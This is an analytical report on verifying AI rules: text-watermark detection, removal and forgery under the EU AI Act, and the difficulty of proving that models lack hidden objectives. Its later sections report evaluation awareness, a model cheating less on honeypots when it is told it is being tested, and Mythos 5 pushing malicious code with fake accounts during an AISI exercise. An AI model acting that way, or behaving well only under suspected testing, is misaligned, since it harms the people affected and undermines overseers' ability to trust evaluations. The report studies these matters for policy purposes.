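In OpenAI's own tests, watermark detection varied with the length and subject of the text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". OpenAI had set the detector to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake, a far looser threshold than a score of 4.

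If an editor checked 1,000 short news items, 50 of them written by ChatGPT, the detector would correctly flag 40 of the 50 at those rates. It would also wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 950, so about one in five flagged items would be the work of a human writer.

According to Anthropic, even a correct detection of its watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If a novelist has Claude translate a chapter, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the novelist wrote the story.

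### Forensic detection

Forensic detectors look for traces of AI generation that no one added on purpose. In text, these include phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses unusually often. Detection companies train classifiers on many human and AI texts.

Detecting the traces a model leaves in its writing is the only method that works on output from a provider that adds no marks. Developers have to estimate its false positive rate from a sample of human writing because they have no key from which to calculate it. The rate may be higher for people whose writing resembles the model's, or for kinds of text that the sample left out. The traces also change with each new model. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, six months after releasing it. In the company's tests, it had caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones.

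### Two layers and few numbers

The Commission had independent experts write the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which translates Article 50(2) into technical measures. The code came out on June 10, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on July 8 and 9, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers that don't sign must convince national authorities one by one that their own methods are good enough, the Commission says.

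Signatories to the Code must mark images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata is hard to forge and the watermark is hard to remove, so each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Forensic detection is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

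The duty to watermark plain text applies only above 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarks harm the quality of only very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. Another reason for a threshold is that marks in very short texts would rarely be detectable (see the table above). But fake product reviews, scam messages and most social media posts are shorter than 150 words, so the exemption covers much of the text that people might most want to check.

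For each of the Act's four requirements, the Code describes a process but sets no minimum performance.

| Requirement | What signatories must do | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Give people detection results that they can obtain and understand | No metric |
| Reliable | Measure error rates on content of varied length and subject | "Low error rates" |
| Robust | Test the marks against ordinary editing and deliberate attacks | None |
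| Interoperable | Give outsiders a common way to reach the right detector | A deadline of February 2, 2027 |

The drafters changed what "effective" means. In January, Puccetti had defined effectiveness as how well a method separates AI text from human text, a measurable property. The Code covers that under reliability and calls a solution effective if people can access and understand the result, which a provider may check with a panel of users. A detector could therefore meet the Code's definition of effective while missing half of the marked texts, as long as people understood its results.

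Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may test their marks on internal benchmarks and report the results. If one company tested its watermark on 1,000-token essays and another on 250-token emails, the first would look better even if its watermark were worse.

Regulators could measure this property with current methods, unlike most of the others in AI law. National authorities can demand access to a signatory's marking and detection tools. They could generate 1,000 texts with the system, run the detector on them and count how many it detects. If it detected 800, the true detection rate for similar texts would be between about 77.5 and 82.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To measure false positives, they could run the detector on 1,000 texts from before 2020, which no current model can have written. They would still need to decide which texts to generate and what detection rate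 is high enough.

The interoperability deadline addresses the problem that each provider's detector recognises only that provider's watermark, so a journalist with a suspicious text would have to try them all. That takes time and raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, and their errors are independent, about 18 percent of human texts would set off at least one. Signatories can solve the problem with a standard way of sending queries to the right detector, a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector, a shared detection service, or another method that works equally well.

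### Signatories, objections and guidelines

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 on November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The others had signed only the part on labelling deepfakes and published text. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek were not on the list for marking, but they must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

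Google signed the EU AI Act Code of Practice on July 24 with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, objects that Europe is adding complex rules while the technical solutions are still changing. Massin also expects overlapping labels and legal notices to confuse the people they are meant to help. The second objection applies mainly to visible labels, because people don't see hidden watermarks.

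The European Commission also wrote guidelines on which systems and content the duty covers. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated July 20, thirteen days before the duty began to apply, and states that the guidelines apply only once the Commission formally adopts them in all EU languages. Even then, they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the article means, as the law firm William Fry notes.

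### Removal and forgery

Light editing usually leaves some of a watermark in place, and a complete rewrite removes it. For edits in between, how much of the watermark survives depends on where the changes are. In Rijo's account of OpenAI's tests, the detection rate fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words had changed.

The red and green lists help explain such a steep fall, though OpenAI's scheme may work differently. If the lists depend on the previous four tokens, a token still counts as evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. When edits replace a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24 percent (0.75^5) still count, and the typical score of a 200-token passage drops from 6.2 to about 1.5. If the edits instead replace a single block of the same size, nearly three quarters still count and the score stays near 4.7. According to Puccetti, Kirchenbauer and colleagues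 found that paraphrasing often leaves long enough stretches intact for the detector to work.

Watermarks can also be removed from images. In 2025, the winners of a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported removing 95.7 percent of the invisible watermarks from the test images with hardly any loss of quality. The contestants were experts trying to remove the marks, so the result is weak evidence of how many survive ordinary cropping and compression.

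A robust watermark creates a risk of forgery. Suppose Claude writes a 200-token answer explaining that two medicines are safe to take together, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". If each token's list depends on the four tokens before it, the change affects at most five tokens and lowers the typical score only from 6.2 to 6.1. The detector would still attribute the text to Claude, although its meaning has been reversed. Forgers can also try to learn a watermark's pattern from many marked texts. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that they could forge or remove leading text watermarks more than 80 percent of the time for less than $50.

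Puccetti concludes that no single method meets all of the Act's requirements, because none both survives editing and resists forgery. Combining signed metadata with a watermark helps, but someone can remove the metadata and then alter the marked text.

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved that a "strong" watermark, one that no attacker can erase without noticeably harming quality, is impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text or picture is still good, and must be able to make small random changes that often keep it good and could eventually lead to any other good version.

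The proof relies on the fact that a usable detector flags very few texts that do not come from the watermarked model. After enough small changes, the attacker's text is in effect a random text of good quality, so the detector will probably not flag it. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

The assumptions are plausible for an essay, which can have countless good versions, but less so for a short proof with only one or two. The theorem also does not rule out watermarks that survive casual editing or take a lot of effort to remove, and most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email will not make that effort. The theorem does mean that "robust" in Article 50(2) cannot reasonably mean unremovable, and the words "as far as this is technically feasible" allow for that.

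Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of some of their models, and someone who runs one of these models on their own computer can usually leave out the step that adds the watermark. Puccetti accepts that open models make marking harder but opposes restricting them for that reason.

### Who can use the detectors?

Article 50(2) requires the output to be detectable, but does not specify who must be able to detect it. Under the Code, detection must be free and open to the public if the public may see the content, except for plain text. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until better methods emerge.

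Providers have used the exception. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* said in October that researchers would get access to its text detector first, while anyone can use its tools for images and audio. In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described its text detector as a private preview for eligible organisations and some business customers. Anthropic's free public checker reads only the signed notes in files.

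There are good reasons to restrict access to detectors. A school could punish pupils because of a detector that is wrong about one honest essay in 100, and a forger with unlimited access could keep altering a text until it produced the desired result. But the restriction also prevents most people from repeating a test. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* observes that only the provider with the secret key can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result. A writer wrongly accused of using AI would have to rely on the company's word.

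Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can comply fully even if a person who receives a marked picture from a friend learns nothing from the mark. Platforms could partly solve this by reading the marks and showing a label. The Code encourages them to do so but does not require it.

On December 2, the day the duty began to apply to older systems, Byrne (2026) reported that large companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools (*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark while working at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

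Watermarks are more widely deployed than the tools that detect them. By early December, Anthropic was watermarking text from 19 models wherever it offers them. On six of the older models, the watermark may fail if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and that companies building on its models have to switch the watermark on themselves. If a European company forgets to, its product may generate unmarked text.

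### California and China

California and China also require providers to mark AI output, but neither requires a hidden and robust mark in plain text, which is the hardest part of the European rule.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect in the same week as the European duty. A later law, AB 853, had postponed it from January 2026. SB 942 applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. China's labelling measures, issued by its internet regulator and three other bodies, have applied since September 1, 2025, together with a mandatory national standard.

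| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Under the Code, signed metadata and a watermark | A mark that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible | Metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label | For deepfakes and some published text | Provider must offer users the option | For content that could mislead the public |
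| Public detection tool | Under the Code, yes, but providers may restrict it for plain text | Yes, free of charge | Not required |
| Online platforms | Encouraged to keep metadata | Must show users provenance data from January 2027 | Must check uploads and label them |

California's law doesn't cover text, so providers can offer the public detection tool it requires without the false accusations that worry OpenAI. But the law also requires marks to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Experts have removed nearly all the watermarks in a set of test images, so whether any current mark meets that standard depends on who is trying to remove it. As in Europe, a provider can argue that nothing better is feasible.

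Most of the Chinese rule is easy to verify. An inspector can check whether a file's metadata names the provider and whether a chatbot's answer carries a label. But the label is lost if a user copies only the middle of the text, and the metadata is lost in a screenshot.

China tries to make up for this through the platforms where people post content. If a file's metadata shows that AI made it, the platform must label the post as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. Identifying AI content from such traces when there is no mark is forensic detection, which the European drafters considered too immature to rely on. The "suspected" label reflects the uncertainty,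 but the measures set no limit on how often platforms may wrongly apply it to human work.

### What existed before the law applied

The main techniques for marking AI output are older than the legal duty to mark it. Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022, and Google published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, after testing it with Gemini users. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024. The EU was negotiating the AI Act during much of this time, so companies may have had the Act in mind, but they were also under public pressure over deepfakes.

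It is hard to tell how much the law contributed to the watermarking of images and audio. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and to audio on July 31, two days before the European and Californian duties began. It presented the May change as a continuation of its earlier work, but the public checking tool released with it would also have helped the company comply in California.

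The evidence is much stronger for text. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but had not released them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. The company was divided, partly because some users said they would use ChatGPT less. The risk of losing usage is a strong reason for one company not to act alone, but it matters less once competitors have the same duty. In January 2026, Puccetti found that no major provider yet offered an easy way to check whether its model had written a text. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks within ten weeks of the date the duty began to apply, and both gave the AI Act as the reason.

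Most of this work deployed existing techniques. Anthropic adapted Google's method. OpenAI built its own, called textGrain, and plans to open-source it. The company said publicly that textGrain matched or outperformed the alternatives it had tried, including SynthID, but Rijo notes that its documents gave no figures for the comparison.

Measurement has advanced less. Before the duty applied, researchers already reported how many marked texts a detector finds at a fixed false positive rate. Since then OpenAI has published such figures for its own watermark, including the unflattering 17 percent, which it might not have done without the law. Anthropic's two public explanations of its watermark contain no detection rate. The Code's signatories were due to start joint task forces in September 2026, partly to develop public benchmarks. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer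 page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, so a minimum detection rate may not come until 2028.

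## Absence of dangerous or hidden behaviour

Testers have to look for dangerous behaviour without knowing what form it takes or whether it exists, whereas a watermark detector works because the provider knows what it put into the text. The hardest case is a hidden objective, a goal that a model acquired in training and pursues only when its input suggests nobody will notice.

A test that catches bad behaviour proves that the behaviour exists, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has a hidden objective and would conceal it from testers every time. The model would pass every test whether or not it had the objective, so even after a million passes the official should still put the chance at 1 percent.

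Testing is still worthwhile because a model that conceals its behaviour imperfectly will sometimes reveal it, but whatever testers find is a minimum. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests leading models, often before their release. It calls its counts of cheating in its own evaluations "lower-bound estimates" because its detection software may have missed some cases. AISI's separate study of four leading models found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. AISI still cautioned that a sophisticated model "might only engage in sabotage when confident of success", which the study's method might not catch.

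### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

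Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The suspicion does no harm if the model behaves the same way without it, and a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one. But a tester who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the suspicion caused it.

The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken the evidence. If 1,000 random runs contain no violations, the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. But if, pessimistically, good behaviour under suspicion is no evidence of good behaviour at other times, only the 40 runs in which Mythos 5.2 did not raise the possibility of a test would count. The bound would then rise to 3/40, or 7.5 percent, and getting it back to 0.3 percent would take 25,000 runs. Even this calculation assumes that a model that never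 mentions a test has not noticed one, and that the 40 runs resemble ordinary use.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company disclosed almost nothing about how those choices changed. Those details matter, since a model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test is a bigger problem than one that answers more politely for the same reason.

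peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the size of one such change. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 percent without it, 53 percent with it). A regulator whose tests looked like tests would have measured about a fifth of Fable 5.2's usual rate on this task. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, partly because it used a single honeypot and the line that had seemed most telling in earlier work.

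Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. That helps until models learn to spot smaller inconsistencies.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept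 it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that everyone involved was simulated, which might seem to excuse its conduct, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Such suspicion therefore weakens good behaviour as evidence much more than it weakens bad behaviour.

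XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from better recognition of tests, so a regulator could draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

### What the laws demand

No law examined here requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objective. The following rules come closest.

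| Rule | Key words | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No release if there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm; capability for a "full shutdown" | Property |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework | Disclosure and process |
| New York, RAISE Act, as first passed | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Property |
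| New York, RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Disclosure and process |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | "Perform model evaluation"; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Process |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | The model "shall be regularly inspected for the existence of backdoors" | Process |

SB 1047 applied to the largest and most expensive models. The critical harms it covered included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill's standard was "unreasonable" risk, so a developer did not have to show that the risk was zero, but it still had to judge how likely its model was to do something that no model had done before.

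The shutdown duty was much easier to verify, since an inspector could ask the developer to shut the model down. The bill also required a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, for instance whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, but would not have certified that the model was safe, although Seth and Sankarapu describe the audit as a third-party safety determination. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever their use, so the difficulty of verification does not seem to be why he vetoed it.

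SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use third parties to assess it. The risks include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. A developer with lax thresholds can comply if it publishes and follows them.

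The act also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That is a sensible target, since people fear deception in real use. But as with Colorado's abandoned duty to report discrimination, a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents.

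The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

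Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Few such tools exist for hidden behaviour. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the capabilities the Act is concerned with. Nearly 62 percent of the relevant coverage concerned models making things up, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. AISI and others test for some of these capabilities, but not with public benchmarks that anyone can rerun.

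The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show compliance, addresses the problem more directly than any of the statutes. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and use testing techniques that minimise the chance of the model deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly. Before releasing the model, they must justify to the AI Office why its risks are acceptable, by criteria they set themselves, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The code therefore requires an argument that the AI Office can question, and doesn't depend on there being a test that could show whether the risks are acceptable.

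China's clause is narrower because it covers only backdoors, which are one kind of hidden behaviour. The Standardization Administration of China does not define "regularly" or name a detection method, though it suggests retraining the model or making it "unlearn" any backdoor the provider finds. Under Appendix B, reviewers check compliance by reading the provider's records instead of searching the model. But the appendix marks its methods as "for Reference", so a reviewer could also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model to see whether the provider's detector finds it. That would verify the detector, although a real backdoor might be harder to find than the planted one.

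### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue in their position paper that laws like these presume checks nobody can carry out. For each law or guideline, they compare the level of model access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the level that independent evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call the difference the audit gap.

Their scale has five levels:

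- asking the model questions and observing its answers;
- reading documents about it;
- seeing part of its internal activity;
- having its weights, training data and training process;
- inspecting it with the powers of a state.

One assessment graded 21 instruments, from binding laws to voluntary guidelines. Green meant that outsiders could routinely check the claims, amber that they could do so in part or with special access arrangements, and red that they would need access that evaluators do not have at scale. No instrument was wholly green. Sixteen were amber, and three were red: SB 1047, SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit for testing stated properties such as robustness, was partly green. A United Nations resolution got no grade.

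Seth and Sankarapu's more useful result is their distinction between claims that behavioural tests can support, such as those about bias and capability, and claims that something is absent, which need other evidence. Tests can support claims about bias only once someone has chosen a definition of it. A tester can easily show that a model can help design a weapon if it does so during the test, but showing that it can't is an absence claim, because the model might deliberately do badly. Seth and Sankarapu recognise part of this, since they say that behavioural tests cannot establish bounds on catastrophic capability.

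The grades are less reliable than the distinction. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text and used secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that what access an evaluator should be able to get is partly a normative question. They gave Article 55 and SB 53 the same access levels, behavioural tests plus documents, but graded Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. The difference depends on how they interpret SB 53's claims.

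SB 53, one of the four texts they checked, does not require the absence of hidden objectives. They first describe the absence of dangerous traits as an "implicit technical assumption" of the act, then a few lines later list "absence of hidden objectives" among the claims it "requires". A developer could admit in a published report that it cannot rule out a hidden objective, describe what it did about the risk, and still comply.

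California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The paper incorrectly states that the act has no civil penalties, and so understates the law's force. However, the penalties enforce only honesty and follow-through. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely and reasonably believes its model is safe will not be fined for being wrong.

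Seth and Sankarapu concede in an appendix that the gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields often settle for documented procedures when full verification is impossible. That explanation fits SB 53 well. Their warning applies better to how people use the resulting documents. A state agency or customer that reads a published framework as proof that the model is safe is relying on a claim the law did not require the developer to prove.

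### Safety cases

One reply is that regulators have never needed certainty. In aviation and nuclear power, companies present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can draw on tests and many other kinds of evidence, and reviewers can challenge each step.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the company's models probably do not have harmful aims that show up everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, attempts to make models misaligned on purpose, how the company trained its current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that some of these arguments show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

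Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Four arguments that each cut the odds of misalignment threefold would together cut them 81-fold. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, so if models can hide their aims, this argument fails along with the tests of the new models. An argument from the training process does not depend on the model's honesty, which makes it more valuable than its modest rating suggests.

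New evidence can also weaken a safety case. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of the cybersecurity incidents disclosed that summer. Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation can rely on safety cases because physics limits how an aircraft can fail, while nothing comparable limits a language model.

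In the risk report, Anthropic also claims that if a model were misaligned, monitoring and restrictions on its access would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases. This approach, which researchers call AI control, replaces the claim that a model has no dangerous or hidden behaviour with a claim about the safeguards around it. People can test safeguards by attacking them. But the most common safeguard is another AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning, and this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

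### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would rather look at a model's internal activity, where a trait might be visible even if the answers conceal it. They cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams that had the data and tools for reading the model's internals did much better than a team that had neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

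Investigators also rely on linear probes, which wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest responses in the laboratory. That error rate works well for a model that deceives often, but if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one. Investigators could sort through the flagged responses, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of deception. Researchers also train probes on kinds of deception they already know about, and a hidden objective might involve a kind they have not seen.

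To turn such methods into evidence for regulators, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot. A developer would state a claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon, and support it in three ways:

- a probe that recognises from the model's internal activity when a request is of that kind;
- an experiment that disables the components thought to cause the refusal and checks that the model then refuses less;
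- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The verifier would compare the results with minimum scores set in advance and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

This would count as verification. Seth and Sankarapu think it is feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (a model's weights), but only for the first kind of evidence and smaller versions of the second. Secure environments are still too slow for models above about 405 billion parameters.

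The pilot's main limitation is that it covers only claims that a verifier can test on a set of held-out examples, which excludes "the model has no hidden objective." The pilot could strengthen the evidence that a model refuses a known kind of request for the right reason, but it would not settle the claims of absence that motivated the paper. Seth and Sankarapu accept that governments should narrow what they ask developers to prove if the internal evidence turns out not to be reproducible.

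### Evaluators inside the company

The remaining reply is to give outsiders the access they lack. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

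In October, Anthropic went further and announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

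An earlier episode suggests why such access is useful. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August because they were assembling records to show METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

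Evaluators who work in a developer's offices are well placed to check whether it ran the tests it described and followed its published framework, both of which SB 53 requires. They can also repeat experiments on a model's internals. But they can't rule out a hidden objective, since Anthropic's own researchers have at least as much access and still only judge how likely one is.

The access came from voluntary agreements. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to admit outside staff. SB 53 requires a large developer to report how far third parties took part in its assessments, and a developer that involved none could comply by saying so. The EU code goes further and calls for signatories to use independent evaluators, but it allows exceptions, such as when a signatory has searched and found nobody qualified.

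Companies that volunteer their models for outside testing can stop doing so. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. SB 53 could make voluntary testing somewhat more binding, because a developer that commits to outside evaluation in its framework must carry it out or risk a fine. The developer can still drop the commitment if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

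## The argument that such rules bring the missing tests into being

One defence of rules that nobody can yet check is that the tests are missing only because nobody has had to build them. Technology-forcing rules, which demand what current technology cannot deliver, rest on the same idea. The think tank Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example.

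Applied to tests, the argument needs four premises:

- A binding deadline creates demand for a test.
- The companies that must obey the rule know enough to build one.
- Penalties make building the test cheaper than failing to comply.
- Someone independent can judge the result.

### The Clean Air Act

Congress required new cars to emit about 90 percent less pollution than 1970 models within five or six years, which no car then on sale could do. *Milestones*, a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covers the limits and their later history.

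| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970, in grams per mile | Original model year | After the last delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 in 1981 |

Carmakers fought the act from the start. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy" (quoted in Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). The act let the EPA give companies that had tried in good faith one extra year to comply, and five had applied by early 1972.

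At the hearings that spring, the carmakers said the technology was not ready for mass production. Engelhard, which made catalysts, disagreed. It had road-tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and saw no reason it would not last the required 50,000. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil, neither of which would be on sale in 1975.

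The EPA refused the extra year, but a federal court told it to reconsider. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) granted the year that April and set looser interim limits. Congress then postponed the full limits in 1974 and again in 1977. By 1975 the economy was in recession and fuel was expensive, and an article in the Congressional Record described officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the industry's finances.

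Even so, most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into harmless gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so unleaded petrol went on sale the same year. These early converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides. A "three-way" converter could, but in early 1975 a General Motors vice president called it "a theoretical possibility". The next year a Volvo fitted with one met the original 1976 limits, the toughest that Congress had set.

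The act looks much better now than it did at the time, when it seemed a partial failure. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* listed missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up in the courts. Cars on the road today are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

The act differs from the AI case in an important way, though, because it forced companies to develop a way to cut emissions when a way to measure them already existed. Federal rules had limited hydrocarbons to 3.3 grams a mile and carbon monoxide to 33 since 1968, so inspectors had a working test before Congress asked for the 90 percent cut. Engelhard and Ford argued about fuel and durability, but neither doubted that an instrument could measure how much a given car emitted.

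### Who had the knowledge

The carmakers also knew less about catalysts than some firms outside the car industry. Dexter found that the core technology of the three-way converter came from such firms, despite heavy spending by Ford and General Motors.

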